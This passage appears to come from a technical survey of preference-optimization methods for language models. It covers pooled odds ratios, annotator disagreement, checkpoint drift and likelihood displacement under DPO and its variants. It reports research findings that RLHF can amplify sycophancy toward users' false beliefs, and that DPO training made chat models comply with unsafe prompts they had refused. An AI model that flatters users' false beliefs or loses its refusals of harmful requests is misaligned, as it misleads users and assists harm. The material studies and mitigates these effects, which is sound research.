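The pooled odds ratio also depends on who is in the trial. If group A were three times as large as group B, the odds ratio would still be 9 in each group, but the pooled value would rise from 5.4 to 6. Morris and colleagues stress that neither number is biased. The 9 compares treated and untreated patients from the same group, and the 5.4 compares two whole populations, each half group A and half group B.

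### Averaging along a curve

Pooling shrinks the odds ratio because it averages probabilities, while a constant odds ratio is a constant shift in log-odds. In the table, treatment raises the log-odds from 0 to 2.20 in group A and from −2.20 to 0 in group B, so the average log-odds rise by 2.20, the logarithm of 9. But the pooled risks are 0.3 and 0.7, with log-odds of −0.85 and 0.85, so the pooled log-odds rise by only 1.69.

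*Rothman diagrams* (Kenah, 2023) explains this with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the risk without treatment and the vertical axis the risk with it, so each group is a point. Pooling two groups gives a point on the straight line between them. Points with a risk ratio of 2 lie on a straight line, as do points with a risk difference of 0.4, so pooling groups that share one of these values preserves it. Points with an odds ratio of 9 lie on a curve, so pooling two different points on it gives a point closer to the diagonal, where treatment has no effect. Kenah proves that a measure is collapsible, in the strict sense, exactly when the points sharing any given value of it lie on a straight line.

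The graph also shows that the problem is serious, with the line far from the curve, only if the common odds ratio is far from 1 and the groups have very different risks. Even then, pooling groups that share an odds ratio above 1 never gives an odds ratio below 1.

Confounding, which occurs when the treated and untreated groups contain different kinds of people, can push a measure past 1. In Kenah's data, from a survey of women in Newcastle upon Tyne, smokers were less likely than nonsmokers to die within 20 years (odds ratio 0.69), but they were also younger on average. Within age groups, the common odds ratio was 1.54, in the expected direction. If every age group had an odds ratio of exactly 1.54, and smokers and nonsmokers had the same age distribution, noncollapsibility could lower the pooled odds ratio no further than 1.23.

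Running the original and trained models on the same prompts rules out confounding by the choice of prompts, but noncollapsibility remains because the prompts have different baselines.

Pooling can change the odds ratio even when the outcome is rare overall. Colnet and colleagues give an example in which treatment raises the risk from 20% to 60% in a small group and from 0.6% to 3.5% in a group ten times as large. The pooled risk rises from 2.4% to 8.6%. The odds ratio is 6 in both groups but 3.9 in the pooled population. The same can happen with a harmful behavior that is rare on average but common on a few prompts.

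### How a KL penalty changes the odds of a behavior

The objective behind DPO leads to a constant odds ratio when refusals earn the same extra reward on every prompt. This follows from the ideal model's formula, p = q·e^(r/β)/Z. Suppose that on some prompt, every refusal earns the reward r₁ and every other response earns r₀. Let Q be the reference model's probability of refusing and P the ideal model's. Adding up the probabilities of the refusals, and then those of all other responses, gives

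P = Q·e^(r₁/β)/Z and 1−P = (1−Q)·e^(r₀/β)/Z.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes Z:

P/(1−P) = e^(Δr/β) · Q/(1−Q), where Δr = r₁ − r₀.

The odds of refusing therefore rise by a factor of e^(Δr/β), whatever the baseline Q. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.22 multiplies the odds by 9.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) includes an equation that gives a log odds ratio of 1/β on every prompt when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

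The next table shows the pooled effect when training multiplies the odds by 9 on every prompt. In each row, half the prompts have one baseline and half have the other, and the average baseline is 50%.

| Baseline rates | Rates after training | Pooled rate after training | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 90% and 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 30% and 70% | 79% and 95% | 87% | 7.0 |
| 10% and 90% | 50% and 98.8% | 74% | 2.9 |
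| 1% and 99% | 8.3% and 99.9% | 54% | 1.18 |

After training, half the prompts produce the behavior about eight times as often, but someone who saw only the pooled odds ratio in the last row would conclude that training had hardly affected the model. The pooled figure correctly describes the test set, where the overall rate rose by only four percentage points. But it is a poor guide to what training would do on a new set of prompts, especially if most of their baselines are near 50%.

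The factor is constant under this objective but not under pass@k, which Matrenok and colleagues also study. Pass@k rewards a model if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its log odds ratio is k(1−P)^(k−1)/β, which falls as the success rate P rises. The next table solves their equation for k = 4, using the value of β that gives an odds ratio of 9 when k = 1.

| Baseline success rate | Optimum for one attempt | Optimum for four attempts | Odds ratio for four attempts |
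|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 26% | 35 |
| 50% | 90% | 62% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 90.1% | 1.01 |

The four-attempt objective gives most of its weight to hard prompts. Matrenok and colleagues reproduce this in DPO by giving each prompt its own β, so a loss can keep DPO's contrast and still aim for different odds ratios on different prompts.

Rewards also vary between responses that share a behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this case for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Their formulas imply that the odds of agreeing change by the factor

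(average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses) / (average of e^(r/β) over all other responses),

where both averages use the reference model's probabilities. (Their own β is the inverse of DPO's.) The factor is the same on two prompts only if this ratio is the same, which becomes less likely when the prompts call for different kinds of answers.

Averaging the exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, so changing β can reverse the effect. Suppose 1% of agreeing responses receive a reward of 5, the other 99% receive −0.1, and all disagreeing responses receive 0. Agreement then has a slightly lower average reward than disagreement. At β = 10, the odds of agreeing fall by 0.3%, but at β = 1 they more than double because the few highly rewarded responses dominate the average. Shapira and colleagues give a similar counterexample and report that reward gaps between agreement and correction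 were common in their experiments.

### From responses to behaviors

The derivation above starts from DPO, whose contrast is a log-ratio, but gives an odds ratio because the two measures describe different things. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time, using 1,000 equally likely wordings, and otherwise gives one of 1,000 equally likely answers. Training then makes every refusal nine times as likely relative to every answer. Multiplying the refusal probabilities by 9 gives a total of 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, so all the probabilities must be divided by 5 to sum to 1, and each refusal ends up less than nine times as likely in absolute terms.

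| | Before | After | Probability ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of a refusal | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| One answer | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All refusals | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 9 |

The log-ratio contrast between any refusal and any answer rises by log 9. Each wording is so improbable that its odds and its probability both rise by a factor of about 1.8. The odds ratio reaches 9 only when the probabilities of all the refusals are added together. In general, if training multiplies the probability of every wording of a behavior by c relative to everything else, each wording's probability changes by a factor of c/(1−Q+cQ), where Q is the behavior's total probability before training, and the behavior's odds change by a factor of exactly c.

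A behavior's odds change because the ratios between the probabilities of individual responses change, and a log-ratio contrast measures those ratios. So although odds may be the natural scale for a change in behavior, this supports ORPO less than it seems to. On whole responses, the odds contrast is practically the same as the log-ratio contrast. On length-normalized likelihoods the two differ, but the "odds" ORPO computes from them are not the odds of any behavior. ORPO also has no KL penalty, so the derivation does not predict how it will change a behavior's odds.

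The example assumes that every wording of a refusal gains by the same factor. A preference dataset contains only a few of those wordings, and a preference loss does not guarantee that the others will gain as much.

### Pooled odds ratios in tests of language models

No published study appears to have measured noncollapsibility in a trained model. A direct test would sample many responses to each prompt before and after training, estimate an odds ratio for each prompt, and compare these with the pooled odds ratio. It would need a great many samples for rare behaviors, such as one that appears in about 1% of responses before training.

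Some tests of language models show how much baselines vary. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which examines how context and wording affect models' access to facts, estimates how much the log-odds of the outcome vary between question templates (different ways of wording a question). The standard deviation was between 1.04 and 1.49, depending on the model and the statistical assumptions. If these differences follow a bell curve centered on a baseline of 50%, an odds ratio of 9 for every wording would shrink when pooled, to about 6.3 at the lower standard deviation and 5.0 at the higher one. Differences between questions would reduce the pooled ratio further.

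The same study reports odds ratios from generalized estimating equations, a regression method that estimates effects averaged over a population. One odds ratio is 0.055, for a model given the full conversation history instead of a fresh context. The odds ratio for a single question in a single wording could be even further from 1.

Pooling can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tests models in Indic languages, uses the same regression method to pool 23,874 responses to 199 harmful prompts. Its pooled odds ratios for language average opposite effects in different models, so it reports the effects of language for each model separately. A pooled odds ratio near 1 can mean either that opposite effects cancelled out or that pooling shrank a strong, uniform effect. A developer can tell which only by looking at the separate results.

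### Annotators who disagree

Preference losses treat all annotators as one judge with one score for each response. Suppose half the annotators prefer response A to response B 50% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. An edit to A then raises its score by 2.20 for every annotator, and the two shares rise to 90% and 50%. As in the clinical example, the pooled share rises from 30% to 70%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled judgments estimates the edit's effect as 1.69, although it was 2.20 for every annotator.

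The gap also shrinks when annotators agree on the better response but differ in how strongly they prefer it. If half have a score gap of 4 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is 2. The pooled share choosing the better response is (98.2% + 50%)/2, or 74%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.05. At β = 1, DPO's best fit therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of the better response over the other by 2.9. A gap of 2 would have multiplied them by 7.4.

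*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) identifies the step in DPO's derivation that fails. DPO can match the average reward only if the average of σ(gap) across annotators is close to σ(average gap). This holds when the gaps are similar but fails when they differ widely, because σ is curved. The paper also proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not generally a Bradley–Terry model, so a single set of scores may not fit the pooled data.

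When annotators disagree about which response is better, pooling can reverse the gap as well as shrink it. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader who score summaries by length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others. Type A's preference for long over medium is three times as large as type C's preference for medium over long, but type A chooses long only 95% of the time, while type C chooses medium 73% of the time. Two mild preferences therefore outweigh one strong one, and DPO would favor the medium summary even though nobody strongly likes it.

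More generally, Shirali and colleagues show that DPO with unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative. This ranking depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In another of their examples, raising the share of a third response among the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They found a similar sensitivity in a survey of 5,101 Americans about how likely they were to consider an electric car. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting scores also reflect how the developers sampled and modeled the judgments.

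Annotators often disagree in real data. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts disagree on 50.1% of the comparisons.

However, trained reward models do not always show the predicted shrinkage. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that the models give similar score gaps whether annotators agree or disagree on a pair, even when the training data include every annotator's label. The derivation describes the best possible fit to the pooled preferences on each pair, but a model trained on only a few labels per pair may not learn which pairs are contentious. If developers replace the labels with a majority vote, they remove the disagreement before training, so minimizing the loss no longer shrinks the gap.

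### Correcting for differences between annotators

Developers cannot determine the average reward from anonymous annotators' pairwise choices. In the earlier example, 74% of judgments favored the better response. Developers would see that same percentage whether half the annotators had a reward gap of 4 and half were indifferent, or every annotator had a gap of 1.05. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses.

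Knowing which judgments came from the same person helps. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to DPO that needs only a second judgment from each annotator. They can also construct a loss that converges to the right model if every type of annotator judges every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no such loss can use the rest. *PEBS* (2026) addresses differences in how annotators use a 0-to-100 scale. Simply pooling their scores fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual rater, so the method estimates a separate calibration for each rater and pulls the estimates partway toward the group's.

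MixDPO, by Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, needs no information about annotators. It treats β as a random quantity that varies between judgments, and its loss is

−log E[ σ(βC) ],

where C is DPO's contrast and E is the average over the distribution of β. Training learns this distribution along with the model. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, with an average of 0.1, and that 88% of annotators prefer the chosen response. Ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 fits this share with a contrast of 20. MixDPO needs a contrast of about 58, because some judgments are only weakly sensitive to the difference between the responses. It thus reverses the shrinkage that pooling causes, provided that annotators differ in the strength of their preferences and not in the direction. β is always positive, so MixDPO cannot represent two groups who prefer opposite responses, a limitation that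 Imai and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested lognormal and gamma versions of the distribution on Anthropic's HH dataset and on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets built to capture diverse values. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's answers to those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
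| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The lognormal version did at least as well as DPO in every row. The gamma version had the largest gains, but it lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH, which is hard to reconcile with Imai and colleagues' conclusion that MixDPO maintains or improves overall performance. The results also don't show that modeling disagreement caused the gains. DPO's β stayed at 0.1, while MixDPO could change its average β during training, so some of the improvement may come from a better β. A fairer comparison would tune DPO's β on each dataset.

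### Drift between checkpoints

Noncollapsibility can also make a constant effect appear to change over time. Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues (2026) show this in *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* for studies that use medical records to imitate a series of trials, each starting later than the last. They simulated five such trials of a treatment that always multiplied a patient's odds of the outcome by 2.72. Patients also differed in an unmeasured trait, such as frailty, and those who remained eligible became more alike over time. Across 100 simulated datasets, the pooled odds ratio rose from trial to trial toward 2.72. With a continuous outcome, the difference in means stayed constant.

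They saw a similar pattern in real data on scaling back antibiotics in intensive care. The odds ratio was 1.68 at the first visit and 5.7 at the second, and a single analysis of both gave 2.53. Nobody knows the true effect on these patients, so we can't tell from the data how much of the rise was due to noncollapsibility.

Developers face the same problem when they compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. In the next table, the model initially shows some behavior 10% of the time on half the prompts and 90% of the time on the other half. From each checkpoint to the next, training multiplies the odds of that behavior by 3 on every prompt.

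| Checkpoint | First half of prompts | Second half of prompts | Pooled rate | Pooled odds ratio against the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 50% | |
| 1 | 25% | 96.4% | 60.7% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 98.8% | 74.4% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 75% | 99.6% | 87.3% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 90% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 2.7 |

Training has a constant effect on each prompt, but the pooled odds make it seem to speed up. By the last checkpoint, nearly all the responses without the behavior come from the first half of the prompts, so the pooled odds closely follow the odds for that half. This trend could also mislead someone comparing two contrasts if one run started from a model whose baselines varied less across prompts.

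Using the same prompts at every checkpoint prevents confounding but not this drift, because the baselines change during training. Changing the prompts adds to the drift. If developers drop prompts that the model already handles reliably, the remaining baselines become more alike, as the patients did in the simulation, and the pooled odds ratio rises.

Gervasoni and colleagues recommend deciding which population the result should describe and how much weight each period should have before choosing a statistical method. For checkpoints, this means fixing the prompts and their weights in advance, then averaging the rate of the behavior at each checkpoint. In the table, the average rises by 10.7, 13.7, 12.9 and 7.6 percentage points. These steps are uneven too, but each one is the change in how often the behavior occurs on those prompts. To find out whether training has the same effect on the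 odds throughout, developers need to calculate an odds ratio for each prompt and then average the logarithms.

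## Checking where the probability goes outside the pair

A preference loss compares only the responses in its dataset, so the model's probabilities for all other responses can change without affecting the loss. The loss can even fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, which is called likelihood displacement. A developer therefore has to check responses outside the dataset to find out what the model learned.

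### Why both likelihoods can fall

A contrast turns two likelihoods into one number, so many different pairs of likelihoods give the same value. In the earlier example, the pair starts at 0.1 and 0.4, and DPO's contrast is the same whether training moves it to 0.15 and 0.3 or to 0.08 and 0.16. The pair's total probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45 in the first case and to 0.24 in the second. The lost probability, 0.05 or 0.26, must go to responses outside the pair, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1.

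*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a whole dataset. If a model minimizes the DPO loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same factor below 1 and give the freed probability to any responses outside the data. The factor cancels in every comparison, so the new model also minimizes the loss. The objective behind DPO doesn't allow this because its KL penalty covers everything the model might write, while the DPO loss uses the reference model only on the compared responses.

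For long responses, the freed probability is tiny. The 100-token chosen response in the earlier table had a probability of 2 × 10⁻²², so losing all of it would have almost no effect by itself. A large fall in its likelihood matters because similar responses, with the same phrases and reasoning, have probably become less likely too.

Some displacement is unavoidable in one common setup, where the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference model, as they roughly are after supervised fine-tuning on them. Their average log-probability is then lower under any other model p, because the average of log(p/q) over samples from the reference model q is minus a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. *MaPPO* (2025) describes earlier work that concluded from this that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen likelihood. The drop is not inevitable when the chosen and rejected responses are both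 samples from the reference model. If two responses start at 0.5 each and training moves the chosen one to 0.9 and the rejected one to 0.1, the average of log(p/q) is −0.51, but the chosen response has become more likely.

### When the opposite answer gains

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They tested the simplest case they could find, in which each prompt contained a statement and the model responded with a single token indicating whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

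| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
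| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The displacement was mostly harmless when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, much of the probability went to the opposite answer. Results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO instead of DPO.

In the earlier three-token example, each token had its own logit, and the chosen token could not lose probability. In a real model, a token's logit is the dot product of that token's vector and a hidden vector that the network computes from the text so far. Changing the hidden vector therefore moves every logit at once. Suppose the tokens have the two-dimensional vectors below, with the first coordinate measuring agreement. A gradient step to raise the log-ratio of No to Never moves the hidden vector along the difference between their vectors, (1, 0). The last two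 rows show the effect of a step of length 1.

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token's vector | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Change in logit | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Probability before | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Probability after | 21% | 1.3% | 78% |

The ratio of "No" to "Never" rises from 6 to 16, as the loss is designed to make it do. But "No" differs from "Never" mainly in being less negative, so the step shifts the model toward affirmative answers, and "Yes" gains the most probability. Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which raises the chosen token's probability, so the net change depends on which effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability rises less or falls more when its vector aligns more with the rejected token's, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align more with the difference between the chosen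 and rejected vectors.

### Refusals that lost probability

For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter as well. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors at each position of the chosen response to get v_w, and do the same for the rejected response to get v_l. Their CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity) is

v_w · v_l − ‖v_w‖².

This score is the bracket from the earlier formula for one DPO step, with the sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose likelihood. This prediction was tested by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with low, middling or high scores. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

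They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked which were refusals. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and when both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on test prompts. The models had started to comply with requests they used to refuse, although no training pair ranked compliance above refusal.

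Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Computing the scores takes only one forward pass over the data, so the main drawback is throwing away at least 85% of the pairs. Filtering also requires a dataset with enough clearly different pairs.

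Kim and colleagues found that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they took a step on a whole batch, many chosen responses became less likely. This suggests that pairs from different prompts can add to displacement. It doesn't contradict the single-prompt results, which record the largest fall over a full training run.

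### Pushing down a response that is already unlikely

Displacement can also come from the downward push alone. Consider a position in the rejected response after the two responses have diverged, and let p_l be the rejected token's probability there. As explained earlier, the downward push lowers that token's logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. With a step of size s, the log-probability of another token j changes, to first order, by

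s · ( p_j + p_l(1−p_l) − S ),

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens except the rejected one. The most likely of these other tokens always gains, because S cannot exceed its probability. Whether the rest gain depends on how likely the rejected token was. The table compares two cases with s = 0.1, keeping the other three tokens in the ratio 7 to 2 to 1.

| Token | Start | Change (points) | Start | Change (points) |
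|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 50% | −1.93 | 0.1% | −0.02 |
| Most likely alternative | 35% | +1.63 | 69.9% | +1.13 |
| Second alternative | 10% | +0.22 | 20.0% | −0.68 |
| Third alternative | 5% | +0.08 | 10.0% | −0.44 |

When training pushes down a common rejected token, all the alternatives share the probability it loses. A rare rejected token has almost no probability to lose, so nearly 99% of what the top token gains comes from the other alternatives. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. Luo, Deng and colleagues reproduced it in a three-class classifier in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They trained the classifier to predict class 0, then pushed class 1 down. Classes 1 and 2 both lost probability, and only class 0 gained. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where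 it reduces the variety of a model's answers.

Squeezing and displacement can each occur without the other, though some papers treat them as the same thing. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and trained it to prefer five correct responses to five wrong ones, leaving its most likely response out of the training pairs. The correct responses gained probability, and so did the omitted one. They also argue that when the chosen response loses probability, most of that probability goes to the model's top response. That cannot explain the OLMo result, where "No" started at 0.85 and was itself the top token.

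The logarithm makes squeezing worse because the loss keeps falling as a rejected response becomes less likely, even when the change no longer affects behavior. Lowering a response's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion has no effect a user could notice, but it adds 13.8 to the log-ratio contrast. With β = 0.1, that alone can reduce the loss on a pair from 0.69 to 0.22. The factor σ(−βC) weakens the push only slowly. At a contrast of 20, when the chosen response has gained on the rejected one by a factor of about 500 million, the push is still 24% of its initial size. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, identifies these already unlikely rejected responses, or "easy negatives", as the main trigger of squeezing.

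Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect by tracking the log-likelihood of the chosen and rejected responses, unrelated responses and the model's most likely output. They trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset for five to six epochs. The log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 11.9, which is a drop in probability by a factor of about 150,000. It fell by 26.4 for the rejected responses and 27.6 for unrelated ones, and rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely output. Because the rejected responses fell further than the chosen ones, the margin grew, and training would have looked successful to anyone who tracked only the margin. Preference accuracy would also miss where the probability went, and Wills and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish that a model's responses have improved.

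The size of the fall varies between models. With the same dataset, the chosen responses fell by 6.2 on Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 on LLaMA-7B, so developers need to measure displacement in their own runs.

### How much the odds contrast protects

Razin and colleagues left ORPO's loss for future work, so we have to judge whether odds help mostly by calculation. Using odds does not limit how far a rejected response's likelihood can fall. Halving a length-normalized likelihood from 0.05 to 0.025 adds 0.69 to the log-ratio contrast and 0.72 to the odds contrast, so odds reward the reduction slightly more. Odds offer protection earlier, while the rejected response is still likely. Halving its likelihood from 0.9 to 0.45 adds 2.40 to the odds contrast, so the loss is often already small before the response becomes rare.

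The odds contrast also fails to stop both likelihoods from falling together when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. In the example that starts at 0.1 and 0.4, the odds contrast rises from −1.79 to −0.89 if training moves the likelihoods to 0.15 and 0.3, and to −0.78 if they fall to 0.08 and 0.16. The log-ratio is the same for both outcomes, but the odds contrast is higher for the one with displacement. If the chosen response is already ahead, the odds contrast is instead higher when both likelihoods stay high, for the same ratio between them.

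In the example with "No" and "Never", the odds contrast also moves the hidden vector toward agreement. With "No" at 60%, "Never" at 10% and "Yes" at 30%, it does so at 42% of the log-ratio's rate, before the outer weight is applied. If the probabilities had started at 75%, 2% and 23%, the odds contrast would have moved the vector away from agreement and raised the probability of "No".

ORPO's supervised term, −log p_w, protects the chosen response's likelihood much more strongly than its odds term does. Suppose a chosen and a rejected response have length-normalized likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.5, and both fall to a tenth of that. The odds loss rises by 0.09, or 0.009 after multiplying by λ = 0.1. The supervised term rises by 2.30, about 250 times as much. Its gradient with respect to log p_w always has size 1, so it still protects the chosen response when likelihoods are low. The factors 1/(1−p)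 approach 1 there, so the odds contrast offers no more protection than the log-ratio. If ORPO keeps the chosen response's likelihood from falling, that is evidence for using odds only if the comparison gives the log-ratio a supervised term too.

### Holding up the chosen response

A developer can add the same supervised term to DPO. A small step then lowers the chosen response's likelihood only if the overlap between the two responses' gradients exceeds 1 + α/u, instead of 1, where α is the term's weight and u is DPO's push. At β = 0.1, u starts at 0.05, so a weight of 0.1 raises the threshold to 3, and the threshold reaches about 9 when the contrast is 20. The term doesn't control which other responses gain. In the refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues, the term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering the data raised them more.

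The drawback is that the model keeps imitating the chosen responses, even if it could already write better ones. For example, in *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026), supervised fine-tuning on part of UltraFeedback lowered the MT-Bench score of Qwen3-4B, which had already had instruction training, from 5.95 to 5.40. MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversations and is scored out of 10.

SLIME, their own loss, combines a supervised term, a margin term and a floor penalty on the rejected response's tokens. The margin term stops pushing once the log-ratio reaches 1.5. The floor penalty grows as a rejected token becomes less likely. With the published settings, it outweighs even the strongest downward push once the token's probability falls to about 1.5%, which directly limits squeezing.

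| MT-Bench score | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |

On Arena-Hard, a test with harder prompts, SLIME also led on Qwen and Gemma, but DPO beat it on Llama, 11.1 to 9.7. Removing the supervised term lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing the floor lowered it to 5.74. This suggests that the supervised term contributes most to SLIME's performance, though each figure comes from a single random seed. SLIME also has seven settings to tune.

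Jian and colleagues build the supervised loss into a two-level procedure. Before each preference update, an inner loop takes several fine-tuning steps on the chosen responses, and a penalty keeps the model close to the fine-tuned result. A second penalty applies when the rejected response's gradient has a larger norm than the chosen one's. By their own bound, this penalty guards against lowering the chosen response's probability, although they describe it as a guard against raising the probability of rejected responses.

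On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method scored 49.3% with Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 44.3% for fine-tuning alone and 35.4% for fine-tuning followed by DPO. With Llama 3.2 1B, the corresponding scores were 54.4%, 50.5% and 49.6%. These main results compare the method with plain DPO, so they don't show how much the two-level structure adds beyond an ordinary supervised term. The inner loop also requires more computation for every update, and it helps only if the chosen responses are worth imitating.

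### Easing off the rejected response

The alternative is to weaken the downward push on the rejected response. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply that response's log-ratio by a factor f below 1. They prove that when the two responses' gradients point in similar directions, one step with this change leaves the chosen response more likely than a DPO step would. The gradients met this condition for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. The change usually also reduces the margin between the two responses.

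The factor also removes the freedom that Kim and colleagues identified. If both responses lose the same amount of log-likelihood, d, the contrast falls by (1−f)·d instead of staying the same. At f = 0.95, the contrast falls by 1 when both log-likelihoods fall by 20. With f above 1, the contrast would rise without limit as both log-likelihoods fell together. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

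At f = 0.95, the perplexity of the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the length-normalized likelihood, so the likelihoods were about 0.22 and 0.05. But the higher likelihood did not make the answers better. On MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 at f = 0.95 and 6.51 with DPO. It scored 6.74 at f = 0.9 and 6.12 at f = 0.5, so the best value of f has to be found by trial.

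DPO-Shift weakens the push on every rejected response, including those that are still common. Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, weakens it only on unlikely ones. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by

g = σ(50 · (p_l − 0.1)),

where p_l is length-normalized and the gradient treats g as a constant. The gate is almost fully open at a likelihood of 0.2, half open at 0.1, and nearly closed at 0. The next table compares methods on Pythia-410M. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls each response's score toward a fixed target. "Extended fine-tuning" trains the model on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer rare when DPO begins to push it down.

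| Method | Gain in margin | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

IPO and Gate-DPO reach the same margin, but unrelated responses lose far more probability under IPO. The methods that limit how far the scores can move all did much better than DPO, while DPO-Shift barely helped here. Gate-DPO works only if its threshold matches the likelihoods the model assigns to rejected responses, which differ between models and datasets. Its margin is also about 40% smaller than DPO's. In tests on 30 prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 chose the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, which is weak evidence of better behavior.

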